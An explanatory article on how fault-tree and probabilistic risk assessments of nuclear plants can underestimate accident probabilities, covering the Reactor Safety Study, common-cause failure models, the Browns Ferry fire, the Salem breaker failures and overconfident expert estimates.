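# Underestimation in fault-tree and probabilistic risk assessments of engineered systems

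## How a fault tree turns component failures into a system probability

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a family of methods for estimating how often a complicated engineered system will fail badly. Engineers use it for accidents that are too rare to measure directly, such as a reactor core melting. Pumps, valves and relays fail often enough for people to keep records, and a PRA combines these component failure rates, mostly by multiplication and addition, into an estimate of how often the accident will happen. The technique came out of missile and aircraft work in the 1960s, and nuclear regulators took it up in the 1970s. In several well-documented cases the estimate was too low, by factors from about four to more than a thousand. In others it was about right or too high.

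### Gates, trees and the chain rule

A fault tree starts from the failure engineers want to avoid and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. AND and OR gates connect the smaller failures to the larger ones they cause. An AND gate means that all of the smaller failures must happen to cause the larger one, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a pioneering PRA of nuclear power plants usually called WASH-1400, illustrates both gates with the electricity supply to a reactor's safety equipment. The equipment runs on alternating current and needs direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either one disables all the equipment, so the two losses meet at an OR gate. If each has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is 0.002.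 Alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on the site. It is lost only if both fail, so those two failures meet at an AND gate. The analyst continues downward until every branch ends in a failure for which statistics exist.

Each gate corresponds to a rule of probability. For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and since the last term is usually tiny, analysts drop it and add. For an AND gate,

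P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is a conditional probability, the chance of B given that A has happened. If A does not change the chance of B, the two events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the analyst can multiply the two probabilities from the records. Otherwise, the records for B alone give the wrong probability. In longer chains, each factor is conditional on all the earlier events, so the third is the chance of C given both A and B.

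Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forward from an initial fault, such as a burst cooling pipe. It takes the safeguards in order and branches on whether each one works. Four safeguards with two outcomes each give 16 possible sequences. Many of these are physically impossible (for example, no other safeguard can run once the electricity fails), and removing them roughly halves the tree. Fault trees supply the failure probability at each branch. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each sequence, then adds the results for the sequences that end in disaster.

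Here is a small example. A plant suffers a fault that needs emergency cooling 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. It has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. Cooling is lost only if the fault occurs and both pumps fail. If the pumps fail independently, the frequency is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 per year

which is once in 10 million years. None of the inputs is remarkable. The plant's staff could check the pump figure with a few thousand test starts. The AND gate converts it into a claim about ten million years, and the conversion relies on the assumption that 0.001 still describes the second pump on the day the first one has failed. A third pump of the same kind would stretch the figure to once in 10 billion years, without anyone having learned anything new about pumps.

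OR gates raise the probability of failure. Suppose both pumps feed the reactor through a single valve that sticks shut once in 100,000 demands. Cooling now fails if the valve sticks or if both pumps fail, so the probability of failure per demand is 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011. With one demand a decade, cooling would fail about once in 900,000 years. The valve is a hundred times more reliable than either pump, yet it accounts for ten-elevenths of the total. In large trees too, AND gates produce very small probabilities, OR gates add them up, and a few of the largest terms usually make up most of the total.

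### The Reactor Safety Study

Demand for an accident probability grew out of an earlier report that lacked a credible one. In that 1957 report, Brookhaven National Laboratory told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated US nuclear power, that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Based on a poll of experts, the AEC put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

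According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a 1965 update of the AEC's accident study made the consequences look worse because reactors had grown, so the agency looked for probabilities to present alongside them. Its contractor, Planning Research Corporation, had very little operating data and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgment, failure data and block diagrams, put the probability between one in 10<sup>8</sup> and one in 10<sup>16</sup> per reactor-year. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of about 20 trillion. Regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

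In a similar dispute over emergency shutdown, the reactor vendor General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when an upset required it at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that shutdown fails about once in a thousand demands. Epler's estimate included causes that disable redundant parts together, such as an electrical fire or a common manufacturing defect. Wellock notes that a defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. A rate of one in 400 trillion is too low to observe, so it can only come from a calculation.

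By 1971 a senator had asked the AEC for the unpublished update, and a federal court had ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. AEC leaders wanted a new study that would put the 1957 report into perspective and reassure the public. In March 1972 they approached Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met him, was persuaded but uneasy, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

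The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Rasmussen's team planned to rely on fault trees, which Bell Labs had devised in 1962 for the US ballistic missile program. Fault trees worked well for individual systems but poorly for representing how a plant's safety systems affect one another during an accident. The team therefore added event trees, adapted from the decision trees of business schools. Wellock regards the combination as the study's key innovation.

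The team modeled two plants in detail and extended the results to a fleet of 100. Surry Unit 1 is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Peach Bottom Unit 2 is a boiling water reactor, which lets the water turn to steam in the reactor vessel. Each was the largest of its type about to start operation.

Rasmussen's team knew the reputation of the method it was using. Earlier calculations of this sort, its report concedes, had generally given failure estimates "so small as to contradict common experience". Its remedy was to look hard for dependencies, and one of its accident sequences for Surry shows what that involved. Grid power to the reactor fails about 0.2 times a year. With the grid down, the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators fails with probability 0.00015. The chance that nobody restores grid power within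 about an hour is 0.2. So

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year

or six in a million. The middle factor is a conditional probability. When grid power is available, the same backup system fails with probability 0.00004, but without the grid its electric pumps depend on diesel generators, one of which Surry's two reactors share. An analyst who had used the everyday figure would have reached 1.6 in a million, nearly four times too low, with every individual number correct.

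Adding up the sequences gave about 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per reactor-year for Surry and 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for Peach Bottom. At Surry the largest contribution, about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, came from pipe breaks between half an inch and two inches across. Rupture of the reactor vessel was estimated at 10<sup>−7</sup> and would have to be some 100 times more likely to affect the total. The study's headline figure, a core melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, is the rounded average for the two plants. For 100 reactors, that means one chance in 200 of a core melt each year.

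This was fifty times the one-in-a-million figure that regulators had been repeating for years. In May 1973, before the team had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen had given the AEC a rough estimate of about one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. The draft of August 1974 put a core melt at one in 17,000. In this case, applying the method more carefully raised the estimate, mainly by counting small leaks, human errors and shared causes.

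Only parts of the result could be checked against experience in 1975. Two of the modeled systems had failed often enough elsewhere for a comparison, and the predictions were within about a factor of 2 of experience. The head of a British reliability service reported that observed failure rates for some 50 system elements had come within a factor of 4 of predicted ones. Those are respectable results, but they concern equipment that fails often enough to have a record. The headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years had no such test. American commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt, which was too short a record to distinguish a rate of one in 20,000 from one in 1,000.

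### A median, and why that matters

The one in 20,000 is built from medians. Rasmussen's team gave each uncertain failure rate a range, and a computer drew values from those ranges over and over (a Monte Carlo simulation) to find the range of the result. The notes to the study's tables of accident sequences state that the summed values are medians, and adding the table's seven core-melt categories for Surry reproduces the published 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. (Strictly, a sum of medians need not be the median of the sum. It is in any case lower than the mean for distributions skewed like these.)

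The true rate is as likely to be above the median as below it. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an accident rate could be 1, 10 or 100 per million years, with equal probability. The median is 10, but the mean is 37 because the value of 100 raises the average. Calculating the expected number of accidents in a fleet requires the mean.

The size of the gap depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Rasmussen's team used log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. For these,

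mean = median × exp(σ²/2), with σ = ln(EF)/1.645

where EF, the error factor, is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The study attached an uncertainty of about a factor of 5 to its probabilities. Read as an error factor, 5 makes the mean 1.6 times the median, and one in 20,000 becomes roughly one in 12,000. An error factor of 10 would make it one in 7,500.

This correction is modest compared with the errors that PRAs have sometimes made, but the choice between 5 and 10 was open to dispute. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged a factor of 5 too small but declined to propose a replacement. They also found that some readers had mistaken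 the study's medians for means, and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did. In a later study of five plants, the Commission plotted medians and means side by side and advised caution with any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

### Where error can enter

Lewis and colleagues accepted the logic of the trees and rejected the charge that the method was fundamentally flawed, but they doubted its inputs. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because they found mistakes and cautious assumptions that pushed it in both directions.

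Dependence between failures is the obvious danger, because an AND gate multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. Surry had two check valves in series to keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipework designed for much lower pressure. Both had to fail for the water to get through, but one could be stuck open without anybody knowing, leaving the plant with only one working valve. Rasmussen's team identified this problem and calculated that an independent monthly test of the valves would make the double failure about 20 times less likely. Even so, Lewis and colleagues considered the study's treatment of shared causes inadequate.

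A few hundred reactor-years of operation were too few to estimate most of the component failure rates used as inputs, so the team took data from fossil-fuel plants and chemical works, and relied on judgment where data on human error were sparse. The range it assigned to a component's failure rate typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000.

A fault tree can also leave out whole paths to failure, and a missing path adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study acknowledges that there is no way to prove a complex tree complete, although it considers a large omission unlikely. Some omissions make the estimate too high, such as leaving out ways that operators could improvise to prevent an accident, for which the study gave little credit.

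Finally, some faults have no meaningful failure rate to enter in the tree. Rasmussen's team found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage and left it out of the total. Design errors are also hard to express as a rate. Testing can reveal how often a pump wears out, but a support designed too weak for an earthquake is too weak from the first day, and so is every copy of it. The team checked a selection of components against their specifications and adjusted the failure rates where it found deficiencies, but errors in the designs it did not check could remain uncounted.

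## Backup systems that fail from a shared cause

In the earlier example, the calculated rate of one loss of cooling in 10 million years depends on treating the two pumps' failures as independent. In a real plant, both pumps probably came from the same factory. They may also stand in the same room, draw on the same water and have the same technician grease them, and a problem with any of these can stop both. Engineers call the failure of two or more parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

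Assuming that components fail independently usually lowers the result of a fault tree more than any other assumption. If an analyst's failure rate for a single pump is half what it should be, the estimated probability that both pumps in a pair fail is too low by a factor of four, which is a tolerable error in this field. Ignoring shared causes can make the estimate for the same pair 50 times too low, and the error grows with each extra backup. The error is nearly always an underestimate, because shared causes make joint failures more likely, and it is hard to think of a realistic case in which one pump's breakdown protects the other.

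### From beta factors to alpha factors

The simplest correction is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. If Q is the probability that one pump fails on demand, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The term βQ covers shared causes, and the squared term covers the coincidence of two separate failures. With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this comes to

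0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.000051

or about 1 in 20,000 demands, some 50 times the independent figure of one in a million. With one demand a decade, the plant now loses cooling about once in 200,000 years. The individual pumps are exactly as reliable as before. What has changed is the conditional probability: on the day the first pump fails, the other fails with a probability of about 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

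Shared causes account for 98 percent of the total, so adding a third identical pump hardly helps. Under the beta-factor model, it lowers the probability that every pump fails from 0.000051 to 0.000050, whereas it would lower it a thousandfold if the pumps failed independently. Making the pumps in a two-pump system more reliable also helps less than expected, since halving Q roughly halves the chance of losing both instead of quartering it.

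The beta factor treats every shared cause as all-or-nothing, which is too harsh for larger groups. A bad batch of bearings might stop two pumps out of four. The Multiple Greek Letter model therefore adds a parameter for each further component. Given that a cause has disabled a pump and at least one of its duplicates, γ is the probability that it also disables another, and δ does the same job for a fourth. For three pumps the probabilities are

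P(a given pump fails alone) = (1 − β)Q

P(a given pair fails together) = ½β(1 − γ)Q

P(all three fail together) = βγQ

The ½ is there because each pump belongs to two pairs. Taking γ as 0.5, purely for illustration, gives these results:

| Model | Both of two pumps fail | All of three pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Beta factor, β = 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
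| Multiple Greek Letter, β = 0.05, γ = 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

Even on the kinder assumption, the third pump is worth a factor of two.

Most US reactor PRAs now use either the Multiple Greek Letter model or the alpha-factor model, which starts from a count of events. In a group of m similar components,

α<sub>k</sub> = n<sub>k</sub> / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>m</sub>)

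where n<sub>k</sub> is the number of failure events that disabled exactly k of them. An analyst can take these counts from plants' event reports. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, a data page for work the laboratory does for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives results in both forms.

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give an α<sub>2</sub> of 0.0107, which means that about one failure event in 93 involves exactly two pumps. Converting this to a beta factor requires counting failed pumps instead of events, because a double failure is one event but two failed pumps. In a group of two, 1,000 events would include 10.7 double failures and produce 1,010.7 failed pumps, 21.4 of which failed together. That makes β about 0.021,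 less than half the value in the worked example. The pair would still fail about once in 45,000 demands, 22 times as often as independence implies. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, notes that the conversion from alpha factors to probabilities differs when plants stagger their tests. With staggered tests, the same α<sub>2</sub> gives roughly half the shared-cause probability.

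The values behind these averages differ widely by cause. When Ma and colleagues sort the pump failures by cause, α<sub>2</sub> is 0.015 for design faults, 0.019 for human error and 0.035 for environmental causes such as heat, smoke or debris. For some other components, the environmental value is as much as 16 times the average. Values also differ by type of component. The laboratory's starting values for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher than the generic ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 percent lower. This is physically plausible, since strainers at one plant often draw from the same river, and debris that clogs one is likely to reach the others.

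### Splitting the difference between two models

Rasmussen's team had no comparable database in the early 1970s. For some systems it used what it called a square-root bounding model. The team calculated a lower bound by assuming independence and an upper bound by assuming strong dependence, then took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The geometric mean is the midpoint between the bounds on a logarithmic scale, and the team justified using it on the grounds that the uncertainty followed a log-normal distribution with the bounds placed symmetrically around its center.

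Lewis and colleagues show how this worked for three adjacent control rods in a boiling water reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. A single rod fails to enter with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability

(10<sup>−4</sup>)³ = 10<sup>−12</sup>

For the upper bound, the team assumed that 1 percent of single-rod failures are failures of all three, which gives 10<sup>−6</sup>. The estimate was then

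√(10<sup>−12</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup>) = 10<sup>−9</sup>

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which is 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the upper bound was equally far from the truth in the other direction.

The reviewers accepted log-normal curves where the team had fitted them to data, and thought the resulting errors were at most a factor of two or three. They objected here to giving an assumption nobody believed the same weight as one with some claim to experimental support. An estimate of 10<sup>−9</sup> implies that when one rod fails, the other two also fail once in 100,000 times, although the team's own upper model gave a rate of once in 100. The problem is clearer with a fourth rod. The lower bound drops to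 10<sup>−16</sup> and the upper bound stays at 10<sup>−6</sup>, so the estimate falls a hundredfold to 10<sup>−11</sup> with no new evidence about what the rods have in common. Without adequate data, Lewis and colleagues preferred to report only a range.

They also compared the study's estimate for shutdown failure with experience. The evidence was the West German reactor mentioned earlier, Kahl, where a badly cured plastic coating had made the shutdown relays stick. Plant staff discovered this in a test, before anyone needed the relays. NRC staff counted it as one failure of a shutdown system in 659 reactor-years, or 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that a shutdown system is out of action when needed is

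0.0015 × 2/52 = 0.00006

or about 6 in 100,000. This is four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

The reviewers recognized that one event is weak evidence for a rate. When many rare failures are possible, one of them is likely to occur, and picking it out afterward as typical is misleading. But the same relay problem had also appeared in tests at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before the plant began operating. NRC staff later did a calculation that again used one failure, but now in 900 reactor-years. For the electrical part of the shutdown system with monthly tests, it gave a value of 8 in 100,000 at 50 percent confidence and 22 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence, which shows how wide the uncertainty was.

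At Peach Bottom, the boiling water reactor in the Reactor Safety Study, upsets in which the reactor fails to shut down account for 40 percent of the core-melt probability, according to Giachetti's *Contribution of Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) to Core Melt*, a 1989 comparison of eight plants. ("Scram" is the industry's word for a rapid shutdown.) The correction multiplies that part by 4 or 5, which more than doubles the plant's total.

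### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire among the electrical cables while checking for air leaks with a candle. It was the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor until then. Safety rules required the cables of redundant systems to run apart, so that a fire in one tray could not disable them all. The cabling at Browns Ferry violated those rules, and the fire disabled a range of systems that the plant's designers had meant to be independent.

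A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The heat boils away the cooling water, which operators have to replace. Many of a boiling water reactor's pumps can add water only at low pressure, so operators keep the pressure down by letting steam out through relief valves. At Browns Ferry, seven of the eleven relief valves failed early in the fire. The staff used the other four until these also failed, five and a half hours into the fire. The only remaining source of water was a pump built to drive the control rods, which could not supply enough for long. Workers restored the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely.

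According to Lewis and colleagues, the people at the plant saved it. They improvised with whatever equipment still worked, though they also made mistakes, such as holding back from using water on the fire at first. The Reactor Safety Study had given little credit for improvisation, so the fire showed that Rasmussen's team had underrated both a shared cause of failure and a defense against it.

The draft of the Reactor Safety Study had appeared seven months before the fire and gave no probability for one. In NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final version, the team explained that it had considered large electrical fires only qualitatively. The team now calculated a 1 in 300 chance that a fire like the one at Browns Ferry would lead to a core melt, and concluded that adding this risk did not change the overall results significantly. A rough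 check suggests that this conclusion understates the effect. One such fire in some 200 reactor-years, times 1 in 300, is about one core melt in 60,000 reactor-years. This single type of accident would therefore add a third of the study's headline rate, though that is well within the factor of 5 that the team allowed for uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues objected to the way the team had reached its 1 in 300. Part of the calculation concerned when the last four valves might have failed. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous, because the core was producing more heat and boiling off water faster. The team assumed that the failure time followed an exponential distribution, which describes events that strike at random with no memory of how long the equipment has been running. It set the average of this distribution to the five and a half hours observed. The probability of an earlier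 failure was then

1 − exp(−1) = 0.63

But this is a property of the exponential curve and would come out the same if the valves had lasted five minutes.

The valves failed because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank that frequent use had emptied, so their failures were not random. The reviewers compared the calculation to watching a car cover 250 miles on a full tank of gas and concluding that it has about a one-in-seven chance of covering 500 on the next tank. They had similar doubts about using an exponential curve for repair times, because every repair takes some minimum time and the curve allows for none. Having found few truly random elements in the accident, they declined to judge whether 1 in 300 was too high or too low, or whether the fire had been a near miss.

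The physical cause at Browns Ferry, cables in the wrong place, has parallels in aviation. The review mentions a Boeing 747 that struck the runway lights at San Francisco and lost two of its three hydraulic systems. The third was far enough away to survive, and the plane landed safely. On the DC-10, the hydraulic lines ran along the partition between the passengers and the baggage, and the partition buckled when a baggage door failed. A fault tree drawn from a wiring or piping diagram would show separate lines in both aircraft, so an analyst also needs to know where the lines run.

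### Both shutdown breakers at Salem

Shared causes reduce the warning that precedes an accident. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred. For every accident, there will be about a hundred occasions on which the first two safeguards fail and the last one holds. Lewis and colleagues saw these occasions as a valuable chance to learn, and a single cause that defeats all three safeguards removes that chance. The Salem plant in New Jersey did get some warnings when single breakers failed, but its staff treated the failures as separate faults.

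Salem Unit 1 was a pressurized water reactor with two circuit breakers in series. Opening either breaker cut the power holding up the control rods, which then dropped into the core. Each breaker had two devices to open it, an undervoltage attachment that acted when it lost power and a shunt trip that acted when it received power. An automatic shutdown signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, while a manual shutdown activated both devices.

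On February 22, 1983, Unit 1 was starting up at 20 percent power when it lost an electrical supply and the water in its steam generators fell rapidly. The protection system signaled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, the operators shut the reactor down by hand because of the falling water. They did not know that the automatic shutdown had failed, and the investigation afterward missed it. Three days later, at 12 percent power, the automatic shutdown failed again, and 25 seconds passed before the manual shutdown. Dircks (1983) told the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart* that the owner recognized the earlier failure only on February 26, when questions from NRC inspectors prompted a closer look at the computer printout.

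The breakers had a poor history. One at Unit 2 had failed during a test in August 1982. According to the NRC, one failed to open during a real shutdown there on January 6, 1983, because of dirt or corrosion in its undervoltage device. The other breaker opened, so the redundancy worked as intended. Workers then cleaned and lubricated breakers at both units, and a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, supervised some of the work. Both breakers at Unit 1 opened correctly on February 20 but failed to open two days later.

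Dircks lists several possible contributors: dust, wear, missing lubricant, corrosion from the wrong lubrication in January, and nicks from repeated operation. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation. The January work orders classified the repair as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review. The repair also did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The plant tested the breakers weekly, but these tests used the shunt trip, which was not the part that stuck, and they may have added to the wear. Each of these problems applied to both breakers.

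Before Salem, reactor vendors had estimated the probability of a shutdown failure at no more than one in a million to one in 10 million per demand. NRC staff estimates were about a thousand times higher, Giachetti reports, and most of the disagreement was about shared causes. At six demands a year, a rate of one in a million means one failure in about 170,000 reactor-years. One failure is not enough to establish a rate, but the Salem failure came after about 900 reactor-years of experience, which fit the staff's estimates far better than the vendors'.

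For pressurized water reactors, the Reactor Safety Study had estimated 3.6 in 100,000, with no contribution from common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team reasoned that a plant has many different kinds of sensor and that technicians do not calibrate them all at once. That was a fair argument about sensors, but the failure at Salem was in two identical breakers. Giachetti, convinced that shared causes must contribute something, corrected the estimate after Salem but added only one in a million, the study's figure for miscalibration of two completely independent systems.

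In 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff recommended changes to plant designs. In the years that followed, vendors and utilities argued that the risk was too small to justify the cost, citing the Reactor Safety Study.

The NRC later analyzed the Salem failures as precursors, real events that would have become core-damage accidents if more had gone wrong. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* gives one breaker a failure probability of 0.0015 and the other a failure probability of 0.19 if the first has failed, so the probability that both fail is 2.8 in 10,000. Squaring 0.0015, as if the failures were independent, would have given about 2 in a million, which is lower by a factor of 127. Nobody at Salem was using these retrospective values in 1983.

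The NRC put the chance of core damage with both breakers stuck at 0.0023 for each event, or roughly 1 in 430. The calculation includes a one-in-ten chance that the operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand. The estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, since the reactor was running at low power and might have needed less cooling and pressure relief than the model assumed.

The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The NRC's *Issue 75* records that the agency required Westinghouse plants and those of another vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. In June 1984 the NRC issued a broader rule on shutdown failures, which included a requirement for a second, different way of cutting power to the rods. NRC staff defended this requirement by citing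 common-cause failure.

In an NRC meeting record, the nuclear engineer William Kerr asks how a different kind of shutdown system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. It was a good question, since a plant that neglects one kind of equipment may neglect another. But different equipment can still help. At Salem, the shunt trips were in the same neglected breakers, and they worked both times.

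### Few events, and mostly between similar parts

Common-cause models have removed much of the error that comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of duplicate components as if the failures were independent. Their main practical weakness is a shortage of data, which has worsened as plants have improved. Ma and colleagues counted 32.8 common-cause events a year reported by US reactors from 1997 to 2001, and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, in which every component in the group failed, fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with very little data for estimating the models' parameters.

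*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), the latest full set of common-cause failure values, is based on reports from 2006 to 2020. The next update was due in 2026, with data through 2025. Only five pressurized water plants have two or more of one kind of steam-driven backup pump in the relevant system. These plants reported no common-cause failures of the pumps and at most one independent failure in 15 years. The estimates for the pumps are therefore nearly the same as the prior, the starting value that analysts derive from other equipment. An analyst reading the table could easily mistake these estimates for measurements of those pumps.

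An industry average can also be badly wrong for a particular plant. Salem's breakers had all been neglected, and an average over well-kept plants would understate the effect of that neglect. For a plant with careful staff and staggered maintenance, the factor in the table may be too high.

The factors mostly describe similar components in one group, such as two pumps or three diesel generators at a single reactor. They do not cover links between different systems. No alpha factor for relief valves would have predicted that a cable fire at Browns Ferry would disable relief valves and cooling systems together. Analysts have to find such links by tracing cables, air supplies and rooms, and then put them in the tree explicitly. The same applies to digital controls, where one fault can affect equipment in several systems at once. (Redundant copies of software raise a further problem, because they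 can share the same mistake.)

The standard factors also don't cover failures shared between neighboring reactors, because the database records events one reactor at a time. Some models still apply them across reactors, for instance to emergency generators at the same site. Ma and colleagues report concern that this makes the estimates too high, since equipment at different reactors usually has less in common. That reasoning seems right for ordinary wear and maintenance but would apply poorly to a flood, which can strike several reactors at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

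Screening can also hide shared causes. Event trees contain far too many sequences to study closely, so analysts discard the least likely ones. Lewis and colleagues noted that Rasmussen's team had looked for shared causes only in the trees that remained after this step. A sequence that requires four failures looks negligible if the analyst multiplies their small probabilities, so it may be discarded before anyone asks whether one fire could cause all four.

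The reviewers proposed starting from the causes instead. They listed eight, among them fire, earthquake, flood, massive electrical failure and human error, and argued that protection against shared failures must rest mainly on preventing or withstanding these. An analyst working this way estimates how often a fire starts in a given room and then works out what else in the room would burn. Giachetti found that by the 1980s PRAs were treating earthquakes, fires and other external events in much more depth than the Reactor Safety Study had, and were giving these events their own fault trees and event trees.

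## Overconfident probabilities for single steps

The calculations so far have treated the pump's failure rate of 0.001 as known. In a real PRA it is an estimate, and the estimates in a single tree can differ greatly in quality. The best come from tests and operating records, but even an estimate based on a long test can be wrong. If a pump starts 1,000 times in a row without failing, its true failure probability could still be 0.003, because such a pump would pass the test about one time in 20. A test in a quiet pump room is also weak evidence of how the same pump would run in a building full of steam.

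When a plant's own records are too short, analysts borrow data from other plants and industries. Lewis and colleagues thought this was the best Rasmussen's team could have done, and often reasonable. But the team derived some whole distributions from a handful of data points, and someone had to judge whether a failure rate from ordinary industrial service would hold during a reactor accident. Reactors also differ. Peach Bottom had an automatic trip on its recirculation pumps that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10. Many other reactors had no such trip in 1975, so a figure that was right for Peach Bottom could be ten times too low for them.

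The remaining inputs come from expert judgment. Bedford and Cooke's textbook chapter *Expert opinion* (2012) describes it as a dominant source of failure probabilities since PRA began. They add that the Reactor Safety Study and a 1977 data standard for electrical engineers both relied on unstructured surveys of experts. *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, written for the NRC by the consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, examined five areas of practice, including component failure rates, earthquakes and human error. It found that most analysts relied on the experts' common sense and made little use of what psychologists and statisticians knew about eliciting probabilities. It also found cases in which expert opinion had worked well.

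### How a narrow range lowers the mean

Analysts usually attach a range to each rate, and the width of the range affects the answer even when the median is right. Under the log-normal formula given earlier, the mean is 1.25 times the median at an error factor of 3 (σ = 0.67) and 2.7 times the median at an error factor of 10 (σ = 1.40).

If an expert gets the median right but states an error factor of 3 when the evidence warrants 10, the mean is too low by a factor of 2.1. In a chain of four such steps with independent uncertainties, the product of the means is too low by a factor of 2.1 to the fourth power, or about 20. An analyst who multiplies the medians instead gets a result 50 times too low.

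This applies when an expert supplies a best guess and a range, but not when the analyst estimates the mean directly, for example by dividing recorded failures by recorded demands. Analysts are more likely to rely on expert estimates for the rare failures that matter most.

### Two pumps with one unknown rate

Even when every mean is correct, an AND gate can give too low an answer if its inputs depend on the same uncertain rate. Take the two pumps again, and suppose that their make is either good, failing 2 times in 10,000 demands, or poor, failing 18 times in 10,000. The analyst considers these equally likely, so the mean is 0.001, and multiplying the means gives one in a million for a double failure. But the pumps are of the same make, so they are either both good or both poor:

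½ × 0.0002² + ½ × 0.0018² = 0.00000164

The expected probability that both pumps fail is 1.64 in a million. Once one pump has failed, the odds are nine to one that the make is poor, and the expected failure probability of the other pump rises from 0.001 to 0.00164. This dependence comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the make, not from a physical link between the pumps, such as the fires and maintenance errors behind common-cause failures.

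Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to it in a 1981 paper on pitfalls in risk calculations. In general, the expected chance that both parts fail is the mean of the square of the rate, which exceeds the square of the mean whenever the rate is uncertain. If X is a log-normal rate,

mean of X² = median² × exp(2σ²)

(mean of X)² = median² × exp(σ²)

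so the first is larger by a factor of exp(σ²). For n identical parts, the factor is exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2).

| | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of one rate, relative to its median | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| Two parts: mean of the square, relative to the square of the mean | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Three parts: mean of the cube, relative to the cube of the mean | 3.8 | 360 |

With a mean of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, the factor of 360 depends mostly on the small chance that the pumps fail about 13 percent of the time. The plant's staff would notice that failure rate within a few dozen tests, so it would be a mistake to take the factor at face value. The factor of 7 also depends largely on failure rates of around 2 percent, which a few hundred test starts could rule out. The effect is therefore a bigger worry for new or rarely tested equipment than for pumps with a long record.

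US guidance, as summarized in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution* (Choi, 2018), says that on each pass of a Monte Carlo simulation the analyst should draw one failure rate and use it for every part that the rate describes. Drawing a separate rate for each pump treats the uncertainties as independent and again gives the square of the mean, which is too low. Earlier in the assessment, the same underestimate can lead analysts to discard combinations of failures because they look negligible. The US standard for PRAs requires analysts to allow for shared rates, although its middle grade requires this only where the effect is significant.

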